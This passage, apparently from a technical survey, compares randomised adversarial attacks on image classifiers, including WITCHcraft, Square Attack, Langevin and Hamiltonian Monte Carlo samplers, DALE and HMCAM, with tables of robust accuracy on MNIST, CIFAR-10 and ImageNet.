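| MNIST, adversarial training | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (another form of adversarial training) | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

On the CIFAR-10 networks, adding PGD restarts eventually stopped lowering accuracy, and on the adversarially trained network, one run aimed at each wrong class did better than hundreds of PGD restarts. On MNIST, PGD with restarts did better than the targeted runs. Gowal and colleagues compared the gradients of the logits at random points around test images and found that the robust CIFAR-10 networks are nearly linear there, while the MNIST network is not. On the MNIST network, even z_t − z_y therefore has many peaks, and an attack that divides its restarts among nine targets has fewer restarts for each.

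This finding is hard to reconcile with Tashiro and colleagues' explanation for the weak effect of ODI on MNIST. They suggest that diverse outputs matter more in networks with more non-linear transformations. The CIFAR-10 network is deeper, but it is the more linear of the two within the ball around an image where the attack takes place. A simpler explanation is that both attacks help when the main difficulty is choosing which wrong class to target, and that neither helps much when the loss has many peaks on the way to the best target class. No experiment has tested this directly.

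Much of the benefit on the CIFAR-10 network is speed. With ODI, 20 runs of 20 steps lowered accuracy to 44.45%, slightly below the 44.51% that tuned PGD reached with 450 times as many evaluations. A tuned version with 20 runs of 150 steps reached 44.00%, while a combination of MultiTargeted and PGD reached 44.03% with over 180,000 evaluations. The tuned version also lowered its step size in stages, so its result can't be attributed to ODI alone. The final figures also don't show how early the larger attack came close to its final accuracy.

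### The cost with many classes

MultiTargeted needs K × N × (C − 1) gradient evaluations for K steps and N runs per target, so its cost grows with the number of classes. The cost of an ODI or Jitter run does not. With runs of 100 steps, the evaluations per image are:

| Attack | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTargeted, every wrong class once | 900 | 9,900 | 99,900 |
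| MultiTargeted, five likeliest wrong classes | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| PGD with ODI, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Jitter, one run | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Schwinn and colleagues cite this growth as a reason to put the diversity into the loss instead. Random weights still partly have this problem, because the chance that a particular wrong class receives the largest weight is 1/C, or one in a thousand on ImageNet. ODI still gained 1.2 points there with 20 restarts, which suggests that a starting point can be useful without picking out the right target class.

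The usual way to reduce MultiTargeted's computation is to attack only the wrong classes with the highest logits. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) also tries them in order of predicted probability and stops at the first success, with little or no loss of strength. Stopping early saves nothing on an image that survives every run, so on a robust model most of the saving has to come from attacking fewer classes. On three adversarially trained ImageNet models at ε = 16/255, Gowal and colleagues needed to target only the two most likely wrong classes to beat PGD with the same amount of computation. Two of these models scored the same under this attack, although PGD had ranked one above the other.

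## What happens when the size or direction of each step is random?

PGD makes no random choices after its starting point. Each step moves every pixel by the same amount, so a run can end up alternating between two points. Chiang and colleagues wanted to explore more of the ball without the extra computation of restarts, so their attack, WITCHcraft, draws a new random step length for every pixel at every step.

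### How WITCHcraft works

WITCHcraft runs like PGD, except that it randomises the step size for each coordinate and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image. At every step, it draws a length τᵢ for each coordinate i, independently and uniformly from [0, 2a], and adds τᵢ · sign(gᵢ) to δᵢ before projecting. Its only setting is a, the expected step size.

A uniform draw from [0, 2a] has mean a and variance (2a)²/12 = a²/3. Before projection, the average step therefore equals a PGD step of size a. Each step needs one gradient evaluation, as in PGD. No draw is negative, so a pixel never moves against the sign of its gradient, whereas the Gaussian noise added in Langevin methods can move it that way.

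The table works through one step on three pixels with ε = 8 and a = 2 on the 0–255 scale.

| Pixel | δ before | Gradient | δ after PGD | Random length | δ after WITCHcraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 5 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | −7 | −0.02 | −8 (clipped from −9) | 0.6 | −7.6 |
| 3 | 5 | −0.9 | 3 | 1.2 | 3.8 |

Each pixel moves in the same direction under both attacks, and both ignore the size of the gradient. By chance, WITCHcraft moves the first pixel much farther than the third, although the third has the larger gradient.

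Projection makes the average moves differ. If a pixel is a distance a from the edge of its interval and moving towards that edge, PGD takes it to the edge. Half of WITCHcraft's draws also take it there, but the other half move it only a/2 on average, so WITCHcraft's mean move is 3a/4.

The fixed step also confines PGD to a grid. With ε = 8 and a step of 2, once the change to a pixel reaches 8 or −8, it can afterwards take only the nine values −8, −6, …, 8. Doldo and colleagues give this restriction as one reason PGD runs into cycles. WITCHcraft can also use the values in between.

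### One pixel and three thousand

In the one-dimensional cycle example, the loss peaks at δ = 1, and PGD with a step of 2 alternates between 0 and 2. WITCHcraft with a = 2 draws each step size at random from [0, 4], which breaks the cycle at once. Each step has a 0.2/4 = 5% chance of landing within 0.1 of the peak until one does, so the chance of getting that close within 20 steps is 64%. On average, the closest of 20 steps lands just under 0.1 from the peak. PGD with a fixed step of 0.3 reaches 0.9, also 0.1 from the peak, in three steps.

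The two-peak example has a low peak at −2, a valley at 0 and a high peak at 3. To cross the valley from the left, a run must be to the left of −2, where the slope points right, and take a step longer than 2. With a = 1, no draw exceeds 2, so WITCHcraft can never leave the lower peak. With a = 1.5, the draws go up to 3, and about a third of them are long enough to cross from just left of −2. A fixed step of 1.5 is always too short. Once across, the run can't return, because it would need a step longer than 3. A fixed step of 2.5 would also cross from just left of −2, every time, so the randomness helps here by providing an occasional long step.

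These examples are a poor guide to an image with thousands of pixel values, because each value gets its own draw and the long draws offset the short ones. If the loss is roughly linear over one step, WITCHcraft raises it by a‖g‖₁ on average, with a standard deviation of a‖g‖₂/√3. For 3,072 gradient coordinates of equal size, the standard deviation is 1% of the mean. Crossing the valley in the example took a draw above 4a/3, which has probability 1/3 for one pixel, but the probability that 3,072 draws average more than 4a/3 is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. If leaving a peak requires all the pixels to take a long step together, WITCHcraft will practically never leave it. If leaving depends on one or two pixels, the one-dimensional probabilities are a better guide.

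In high dimensions, the randomness mostly changes the step's direction. Before projection, a WITCHcraft step has a Euclidean length about 15% greater than the sign step's and makes an angle of about 30° with it. WITCHcraft can therefore move sideways along a ridge where PGD would repeat the same moves. At a corner of the cube where every gradient sign points outwards, however, projection cancels steps of any length, so WITCHcraft stays there.

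### What WITCHcraft gained

Chiang and colleagues attacked the two adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues had released, using a radius of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The table gives robust accuracy for each number of gradient evaluations, counted for an image that survives the whole attack.

| Network | Evaluations | PGD | WITCHcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% |
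| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 (ten restarts of 20 steps) | 45.21% | – |
| MNIST | 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST | 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, WITCHcraft's random steps lowered accuracy by 1.12 points more than PGD at 20 steps, but by only 0.09 points more at 100 steps. The latter gap is nine images in 10,000, and new random starts could easily reverse it. WITCHcraft with 100 steps matched ten restarts of PGD with half the computation, but a single 100-step run of PGD came within 0.08 points of those restarts. Most of the reduction in computation therefore comes from making one long run instead of ten short ones. On MNIST, WITCHcraft lowered accuracy by 0.84 points more than PGD at 100 steps and 0.91 points more at 500, and 100 steps of WITCHcraft did better than 500 of PGD.

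Three of the PGD figures are older than WITCHcraft. The leaderboard in *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists the 47.04% as a 2017 entry and the 45.21% as a 2018 entry, and the same group's *mnist challenge* (2017) lists the 92.52%. Chiang and colleagues chose their settings to mirror these entries, according to their 2020 slides. WITCHcraft stops at its first success, so if the leaderboard's PGD returned the last point of each run, as many implementations did, part of the gap comes from that difference.

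Chiang and colleagues tested how far the gains depended on PGD's step size by varying the step size for both attacks at 40 steps. On CIFAR-10, with expected steps from about 2 to 8 on the 0–255 scale, both attacks gave accuracies between roughly 45.3% and 45.8%, a difference of half a point at most. Tuning improved PGD as well. WITCHcraft did at least as well as PGD except at very small steps, where the randomness had little effect, and it gave the lowest accuracy of all at an expected step of 3. They don't report the same test at 20 steps, where the gap between the attacks in the table is widest.

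The sweep on MNIST is better evidence for random steps. At every expected step from 0.05 to 0.25, WITCHcraft reduced accuracy further than PGD did at any fixed step in that range. But all the accuracies were between about 91.5% and 92.5%, and the MNIST leaderboard lists 89.62% for 100-step PGD with 50 restarts. That attack used ten times the computation of the longest WITCHcraft run, but it found adversarial examples that random step lengths had not.

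Chiang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of steps, averaging eight trials on CIFAR-10 and six on MNIST. They describe WITCHcraft's lead on CIFAR-10 as widening with more steps, but in their table it shrinks from 1.12 points to 0.09. They do not give the step size used for the curves, which may differ from the one used for the table.

They hypothesise that the gains come from random steps escaping local optima better, but their experiments measured only accuracy, not the path each run took. Breaking cycles would produce the same figures, and so might varying the step length within a run. They did not test a version that draws one random length per step and uses it for every pixel, or one that follows a fixed schedule of long and short steps. Either would help to separate these explanations.

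A drawback of random steps is that they rule out the early stopping that Doldo and colleagues used on PGD. If WITCHcraft returns to an earlier point, it may still take a new path because its next random draws will differ. It therefore needs the full number of steps for every image that is still classified correctly.

Chiang and colleagues hoped that attacks requiring less computation would reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. *Make Some Noise* tested a related idea in training with one-step attacks, which is prone to catastrophic overfitting, where the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. A baseline called RandAlpha computes a one-step perturbation from a random start and multiplies it by random factors between 0 and 1. It avoided catastrophic overfitting at every radius tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number photographs, and did better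 than a method that checks several lengths and picks one. The random factors also halve the perturbation on average, which might alone explain some of the benefit.

### A random number of pixels

Under the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute changes, an attack has to choose how many pixels to change at each step. The steepest step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, which is slow. An earlier attack, SLIDE, changes a fixed share of the coordinates at each step, 1% by default. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, instead draw the number of coordinates, k, at random from 5 to 20 and change each by α/k. On CIFAR-10 they used α = 1 and a radius of 12, so each chosen coordinate changes by between 0.05 (k = 20) and 0.2 (k = 5), and the total change per step is always 1.

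Maini and colleagues observed that varying k reduced gradient masking, but they give no figures for the same attack with a fixed k. Their other results show that much masking remained. A CIFAR-10 network trained against this attack kept 69.1% accuracy under it, with ten restarts, but only 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients. For an MNIST network trained against maximum-norm perturbations, the corresponding accuracies were 61.8% and 5.3%.

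Later work set k by a rule. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, point out that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so changing one pixel can't use up a large ℓ1 budget. A pixel of random brightness can move by 0.5 on average in a given direction, so using up a radius of 12 means changing about 24 pixels. Their exact calculation gives slightly more. Their attack, ℓ1-APGD, begins by moving a fifth of all coordinates. At regular checkpoints, it resets k to two thirds of the number of coordinates changed by its best perturbation so far. It also adapts the step size and projects exactly onto the valid images inside the ball. Earlier attacks used an approximate projection that couldn't reach some of those images.

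In Croce and Hein's plots for two CIFAR-10 networks, 25 steps of ℓ1-APGD did better than 100 steps of either SLIDE or the attack with random k. Using the exact projection in the older attacks improved them only slightly, so it explains only part of the difference. Maini and colleagues had reported ℓ1 robust accuracies of 54.0% and 53.0% for two networks trained against several norms at once. An ensemble built around ℓ1-APGD lowered these to 46.8% and 46.5%. No experiment isolates the choice of k, but adapting it to the image worked at least as well as varying it randomly.

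### Random changes, kept only if they help

WITCHcraft takes its signs from the gradient and randomises only the lengths. The Random Directional Attack (RDA), which Luo, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Random Directional Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, uses one gradient as a starting point and then searches by trial and error. It keeps a direction v and always submits the image x + ε · sign(v). At first v is the gradient at the clean image, so the first attempt is FGSM. Each round then goes as follows:

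1. For every whole angle from −180° to 180° except 0°, pick ten coordinates of v at random, group them into five pairs and rotate each pair by that angle. This gives 360 candidate directions.
2. Try the candidates in random order, and accept the first that lowers the model's probability for the true class.
3. Stop if the model errs, or if none of the candidates helps.

The image depends only on the signs of v, so a candidate can change at most ten pixel values, each from one extreme to the other. RDA therefore moves between corners of the cube and can leave corners where PGD and WITCHcraft would be stuck.

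Luo and colleagues tested RDA on undefended networks, measuring success only on images the networks had classified correctly. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, FGSM succeeded on 44.6% of images, the basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) on 92.2%, the same method with momentum on 92.0%, and RDA on 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, both iterative methods already succeeded on at least 99.6% of images at the smallest radius, leaving almost no room for improvement. On ten ImageNet classes, both iterative methods reached 100% at every radius, while RDA reached 98.9% at the smallest.

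Luo and colleagues call RDA a one-step attack because its final perturbation has the same form as FGSM's, but finding that perturbation on MNIST at ε = 0.1 took an average of 69 rounds per image, and each round can require up to 360 forward passes. The comparison uses the same radius for every method but does not equalise computation. It also gives the iterative methods no restarts and includes no defended networks, so a four-point lead on MNIST is weak evidence that random search beats following the gradient.

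RDA can rely heavily on its first direction. When the search started from another network's gradient, success fell from 98.9% to 73.2% on the ImageNet classes at ε = 0.03, but only from 96.2% to 95.9% on MNIST at ε = 0.1. The search changes only ten of an ImageNet image's 150,528 values at a time, so it has trouble recovering from a poor start.

### Square Attack

Square Attack also keeps a random change only if it helps, but it changes whole blocks of pixels and needs no gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for attackers who can see only a model's scores. For the maximum norm it works like this:

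1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, setting each colour channel of each stripe to +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, and for each colour channel draw +2ε or −2ε and add it to every pixel in the square.
3. Project onto the ball and the pixel range. The whole square is now at +ε or −ε in each channel, apart from pixels that reached 0 or 1 first.
4. Keep the change if it raises the margin loss, and otherwise undo it.
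5. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the model errs or the queries run out.

A query is one forward pass. The default first square covers 5% of the image, which is 7 × 7 pixels on CIFAR-10.

The form of the random changes strongly affects how many queries an attack needs. On an undefended ImageNet network, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared random changes that alter the same number of pixels. Scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, a square with independent signs took 153, and a square with one sign per colour channel took 73. All three versions eventually succeeded on every image. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the advantage of squares to convolutional networks, whose filters read small square patches, because a square fully covers more of these patches than any other shape of the same area.

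Square Attack did well on networks whose gradients mislead PGD. The table gives robust accuracy, with Square Attack run once per row. The first three rows use the maximum norm and 20,000 queries. The last two use a version of the attack adapted to the Euclidean norm, with 10,000 queries.

| Network | PGD, one run | PGD with restarts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing, ε = 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000 runs) | 6.1% |
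| MNIST, logit squeezing, ε = 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000 runs) | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing, ε = 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100 runs) | 7.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, Euclidean ε = 2 | 79.6% | 59.8% (100 runs) | 16.7% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, Euclidean ε = 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100 runs) | 2.4% |

On the two MNIST logit defences, Square Attack reduced accuracy to a similar level as PGD with restarts, using a hundredth as many passes and less computation per pass. On CIFAR-10, PGD with restarts remained stronger. The last two rows show attacks on a network under a different norm from the one it was trained for, where its gradients are known to be unhelpful. PGD was much weaker than Square Attack there, even with a hundred restarts.

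On the same MNIST network under the maximum norm, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 89.62% for PGD with 50 restarts and 91.00% for WITCHcraft's longest run. Square Attack used 50 restarts of 20,000 queries, or a million forward passes, while PGD used 5,000 gradient evaluations. With this much computation, random search found adversarial examples that PGD's restarts had missed for more than 1% of images.

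Random search is a poor substitute for gradients when the gradients are informative. Croce and Hein adapted Square Attack to the ℓ1 norm and gave it 5,000 queries on each of twelve CIFAR-10 networks. ℓ1-APGD, with 100 gradient steps, reduced accuracy by 8 to 23 points more than Square Attack on eleven networks. The twelfth used a defence known for heavy gradient masking, and Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.2%, while ℓ1-APGD reduced it only to 41.4%.

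## Does sampling perturbations find stronger ones than climbing the loss?

PGD, WITCHcraft and Square Attack search for a single perturbation with as high a loss as possible. An attacker can instead sample perturbations from a probability distribution over the ball that makes those with a higher loss more likely. A sampler sometimes moves to a perturbation with a lower loss, so in principle it can leave a poor local maximum where PGD would stay for the rest of a run.

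### From a maximum to a distribution

A common choice is the Gibbs density on the ball:

p(δ) = exp(L(x + δ) / T) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and T is the temperature. At a high temperature, the density is almost uniform, and as T falls towards zero, it concentrates on the perturbations with the highest loss. *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) uses this density as the starting point for its training method, ATENT.

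The two-peak example, with a lower peak on the left and a higher one on the right, shows why sampling is appealing. PGD with small steps and a uniform start finds the higher peak half the time. The table gives the probabilities that an exact draw from the Gibbs density causes an error, if only a loss above 1.5 counts as an error.

| Temperature | On the side of the higher peak | Adversarial | Density in the valley, relative to the lower peak |
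|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (uniform) | 50% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 71% | 35% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 59% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 91% | 0.005% |

At T = 0.2, a single exact draw would be adversarial 91% of the time. But drawing exactly from such a density for a neural network is impossible without knowing the loss over the whole ball. Practical samplers move through the ball in small steps, so one that starts on the left has to cross the valley. The last column shows why crossing gets harder at low temperatures, the same temperatures that make an adversarial draw likely.

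### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is a standard way to sample from such a density with gradients. Each step adds a multiple of the gradient and some random noise, and then projects:

δ ← Π[δ + η∇L(x + δ) + √(2ηT) · ξ]

Π is the projection onto the ball, η is the step size, and ξ has an independent standard normal value for every coordinate. Each step takes one gradient evaluation, as in PGD. Over k steps in a region of constant gradient, the gradient terms add up to kη times the gradient, while the noise terms partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √(2kηT) in each coordinate. This balance makes the positions follow the Gibbs density in the long run if the steps are small. At T = 0, the noise disappears and the update is plain gradient ascent.

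The temperature that works in one dimension is far too high for an image. Suppose the loss is linear, all 3,072 gradient coordinates have the same size, and the loss rises by 1 from the clean image to the best corner of the ball. An exact draw at T = 1 would then raise the loss by only 0.0001 on average, because the ball contains far more points with a moderate loss than with a high one, and the density at T = 1 is only slightly greater at the high ones. The average draw reaches 90% of the possible rise only when T falls to about 0.00003. At that temperature, a point with a loss 0.01 below a peak is about 10¹³³ times less likely than the peak, so a run of a few hundred steps has little chance of crossing even a shallow valley.

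Jagatap and colleagues' settings fit this calculation. They set T = 1 in their density but multiply the noise in the update by 0.001, which amounts to a temperature of 10⁻⁶. With so little noise, the sampler is close to gradient ascent.

Langevin samplers also have uses other than attacks. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares PGD with a sampler that generates images that are likely according to the classifier's own scores. Both methods increase the first term of the cross-entropy, log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − z_y, but only PGD also lowers the true logit z_y. The paper therefore describes PGD as a biased sampler, and this bias drives the image towards an error.

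### A Langevin attack against PGD

Jagatap and colleagues ran their sampler as an attack on a CIFAR-10 network and compared it with PGD at 20 steps each. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Radius | PGD | Langevin attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.83% | 79.95% |
| 4/255 | 73.35% | 73.76% |
| 8/255 | 57.23% | 59.69% |
| 12/255 | 39.37% | 47.53% |

The Langevin attack was weaker at every radius. Jagatap and colleagues describe the two attacks as similar in strength, which is fair at the two smaller radii but not at 12/255, where the gap is more than eight points.

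The noise probably doesn't explain the sampler's weaker results. With the step size Jagatap and colleagues used in training, it has a standard deviation of about 0.0001 per pixel and step, while a radius of 8/255 is 0.031. A more important difference is that their update uses the gradient itself, while PGD uses only its sign. Pixels with small gradients then move slowly and may end the run well inside the ball. This would weaken the attack more at larger radii, as the table shows. The sampler was also at a disadvantage because the network had been trained on perturbations from the same sampler. A fairer test of the noise would add it to PGD's sign step and attack a network trained in some other way.

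### DALE and the noisy sign step

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, arrived at a noisy sign step from a theory of adversarial training. They proved that training on the worst perturbation of each image is equivalent to training on the average loss under a suitable distribution of perturbations. Under a limit on how concentrated this distribution may be, its density is

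λ(δ) = max(0, ℓ(x + δ) − μ) / γ

where ℓ is a loss that is never negative, and μ and γ are constants for each image. Perturbations with a loss below the cut-off μ have zero density. As γ approaches zero, the cut-off rises to the maximum loss and only the worst perturbations remain. An average can't exceed a maximum, so the change of aim cannot by itself reveal a higher loss. It helps an attacker only if good perturbations are easier to draw than to climb to.

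The constants μ and γ are unknown in practice, so Robey and colleagues set μ = 0, which makes the density proportional to the loss. They call this version over-smoothed. Sampling exactly from this density raises the average loss above that of uniform random points by the variance of the loss at uniform points divided by its mean there. If that mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.01, the increase is 0.0001. With the same standard deviation and a linear loss whose gradient coordinates are all equal, a full sign step on a CIFAR-10 image would raise the loss by 0.96.

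Their training algorithm, DALE (short for dual adversarial learning), relies on a sampler with much less noise than exact sampling would require. Its update is

δ ← Π[δ + η · sign(∇log ℓ(x + δ) + √(2ηT) · ξ)]

Each coordinate of the noise ξ has a Laplace distribution with density ½exp(−|u|). At T = 0, only the gradient of log ℓ remains inside the sign function. This gradient equals ∇ℓ/ℓ, and dividing by a positive loss doesn't change any signs, so the update is exactly PGD's sign step.

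Taking the logarithm of the cross-entropy matters when there is noise, because on a very confident model even weak noise would swamp the cross-entropy's tiny gradient. On such a model, the logarithm is close to the margin loss and keeps a usable gradient unless the computer has already rounded the cross-entropy to zero.

Noise inside the sign can reverse a pixel's direction, which never happens in WITCHcraft. Let g be one coordinate of ∇log ℓ, let s = √(2ηT), and suppose g is positive. The pixel moves the wrong way if g + sξ is negative, which means ξ < −g/s. The probability is the area under the left tail of the Laplace density:

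∫ ½eᵘ du from −∞ to −g/s = ½exp(−g/s)

By symmetry, the pixel moves the wrong way with probability ½exp(−|g|/s) whether g is positive or negative. It moves the right way the rest of the time, so its average move in the right direction, before projection, is η(1 − exp(−|g|/s)).

| Size of the gradient coordinate | Chance of moving the wrong way | Average move, as a share of PGD's step |
|---|---|---|
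| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1s | 45% | 10% |
| s | 18% | 63% |
| 5s | 0.3% | 99.3% |

On average, the noisy sign step is a compromise between following the gradient and following its sign. The average move is about η\|g\|/s, which is proportional to the gradient, when a gradient coordinate is much smaller than s, and close to PGD's full step when it is much larger.

Sampling is less good at escaping local maxima. Suppose the two-peak example shows the log of a loss, so that the slope has size 1 everywhere, with s = 1 and a step of 0.3. To cross the valley directly, a run at the lower peak needs seven steps in a row towards it. Each has an 18% chance, so the probability of all seven is about 7 in a million. In an image, every pixel also gets its own noise, and the separate draws largely offset each other, as WITCHcraft's random lengths do, so the noise mostly slows the climb.

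Robey and colleagues' algorithm listing has a different update, without the sign:

δ ← Π[δ + η∇log ℓ(x + δ) + √(2ηT) · ξ]

At T = 0, the update in the listing is gradient ascent on log ℓ, not the sign step. When the noise is inside the sign, the effect of s depends on the size of the gradient, while in the listing s directly sets how far a pixel moves at random. The calculation of wrong-way moves applies only when the noise is inside the sign.

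Either way, the noise was small. They tried values of s from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹ and found that the trained networks became less robust above 10⁻⁴. They chose 10⁻⁴ for CIFAR-10 and 10⁻³ for MNIST. Without the sign, 10⁻⁴ is 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 radius. With the sign, if log ℓ rises by 1 across the radius and all coordinates contribute equally, each gradient coordinate is about 0.01, or 100 times s, so almost no pixel ever moves the wrong way. Real gradients are unequal, so the noise would affect the pixels with the least influence on the loss.

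### What DALE's results measure

In the DALE experiments, Robey and colleagues trained networks with the sampler and then attacked them with PGD. A high accuracy in the table below means that the network resists PGD well. All the networks have the same architecture, and the attack is 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
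| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART (a further form of adversarial training) | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, fixed weight on clean images, best result | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, adaptive weight, best result | 82.1% | 51.7% |

The best DALE network kept 3.6 points more accuracy than the PGD-trained one, but they differed in more than the sampler. DALE also adds a loss on clean images, and adjusts its weight during training to keep that loss below a chosen limit. With a fixed weight, DALE's best result was no better than TRADES or MART. The two methods also used different losses to find perturbations. The PGD baseline used cross-entropy, while DALE on CIFAR-10 used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gain therefore can't be attributed to the noise, and it is weak evidence of how strong the sampler would be as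 an attack on a fixed network.

Robey and colleagues also projected MNIST perturbations onto the two directions in which the images vary most. DALE's perturbations varied less along the second direction than those of PGD and FGSM, and Robey and colleagues took this as a sign that DALE finds stronger perturbations. But the projections show where the perturbations lie and don't measure how high their losses are.

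The tables on DALE in Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), again report the accuracy of trained networks. The thesis also compares APGD with an attack called BETA at 30 steps each, but BETA is not a Langevin sampler. None of these works shows how a Langevin attack would compare with APGD on the same network with equal gradient evaluations. APGD would be a harder test than the PGD in Jagatap and colleagues' comparison because it adapts its step size.

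### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Langevin samplers explore slowly because fresh noise at every step keeps changing their direction. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives the sampler momentum, so that it can travel farther before it turns. The usual picture is a puck sliding without friction over a surface that is low where the probability is high. The puck has potential energy U = −log p, which depends on its position, and kinetic energy K, which depends on its momentum v. One round goes as follows:

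1. Draw a random momentum from a normal distribution.
2. Simulate the motion for a fixed number of steps, letting the slope change the momentum and the momentum change the position.
3. Compare the total energy H = U + K before and after. Accept the new position with probability min(1, exp(H_before − H_after)), and otherwise stay at the old one.

Exact motion would keep H constant, so every move would be accepted. Simulating the motion in finite steps introduces small errors, which the third step corrects. Without this correction, the positions would not follow the intended distribution exactly. DALE's sampler omits it, as Langevin methods often do.

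HMC also offers one explanation for the sign in PGD. In HMC, the position changes at a rate equal to the derivative of the kinetic energy K with respect to the momentum v. With the usual K = ½‖v‖², this rate is v. If K is instead the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates, the rate is sign(v). Robey and colleagues obtain the sign in DALE's update this way, by drawing the momentum from a Laplace distribution.

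*A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kinetic energy to present FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum as special cases of HMC. It treats PGD restarts as parallel chains that never influence each other. Its attack, HMC with accumulated momentum (HMCAM), continues a single chain from the last point it accepted. A continued chain doesn't necessarily explore better than restarts, because a new random start can land beyond a valley that the chain would have to cross.

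Each round of HMCAM starts with zero momentum and works like this:

1. Compute the gradient, and update a running average of the gradients and another of their squares.
2. Move each pixel in the direction of the sign of its average gradient. The step is longer where recent gradients have been small, but never exceeds ε.
3. Project onto the ball, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
4. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_after − H_before)), where H is now the loss plus the kinetic energy.

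The exponent has the opposite sign from the one in ordinary HMC because the attack is designed to find a high loss rather than a low energy. The attack always accepts a round that ends with a higher H. If H falls by 0.1, the chance of acceptance is 90%, and if it falls by 1, the chance is 37%.

This acceptance draw is the only randomness in HMCAM, because the momentum always starts at zero. When the climb raises H, the attack is deterministic. HMC's guarantee depends on reversible motion, which the running averages break, so the accepted points may not follow the intended distribution. In practice, HMCAM is an attack with momentum and adaptive steps that occasionally rejects a bad result.

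### What HMCAM gained

Wang and colleagues attacked four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 with 100 iterations per attack. They split HMCAM's iterations into two rounds of 50 and also tested a version with a single round of 100. The table gives white-box success rates, the share of attacked images that the network misclassified.

| Network | PGD | PGD with momentum | One round of 100 | HMCAM, two rounds of 50 |
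|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32 | 98.12% | 98.93% | 98.76% | 98.76% |
| ResNeXt | 96.60% | 98.02% | 97.65% | 97.75% |
| DenseNet121 | 95.34% | 97.83% | 96.49% | 96.39% |
| VGG16 | 80.55% | 83.64% | 86.76% | 93.29% |

HMCAM was slightly weaker than PGD with momentum on three of the four networks, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, but 9.7 points stronger on VGG16. A single round gained 3.1 of those 9.7 points, so that part of the gain comes from the averaging and the adaptive steps. Splitting the same number of iterations into two rounds gained the other 6.5.

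The split may have helped for reasons other than randomness. HMCAM's formula divides each step by 1 − 0.95ᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the round began. If the gradients keep the same size and the ε limit doesn't apply, the first step of a round is about 18 times as long as the fiftieth. A second round starts again with long steps, which can carry the image out of a region where short steps had stalled. Two rounds also give the attack two chances if an image counts as broken when either end point fools the network. Testing a version that always accepts the end point would separate these effects from the effect of random acceptance, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

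In the plots of the first ten iterations, HMCAM was ahead of PGD with momentum throughout, which also fits this explanation because HMCAM takes its longest steps first. The white-box table contains no adversarially trained network, and PGD already fooled three of the four networks so often that no attack could have improved on it much. HMCAM gained more consistently when its perturbations had to transfer to other networks.

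### Perturbations that interact

PGD attacks every image separately. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, instead treat a batch of perturbed images as samples from one distribution and let them influence each other. Their aim is a distribution that has a high average loss and also lies far from the original one. In the stronger of their two versions, the distributionally adversarial attack (DAA) replaces the gradient for image i inside PGD's sign step with

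∇L(xᵢ) + (c/M) Σⱼ [K(xᵢ, xⱼ)∇L(xⱼ) + ∇ⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

M is the number of images in the batch, c sets the strength of the interaction, and ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to xⱼ. The kernel K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/h) is 1 for identical images and falls towards zero as they move apart. The first term in the sum moves each image along the loss gradients of similar images, and the second pushes similar images apart.

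With c = 0, the sum disappears and the attack is PGD. With a single image, the sum adds only a positive multiple of the image's own gradient, which doesn't change the sign, so DAA has no advantage over PGD.

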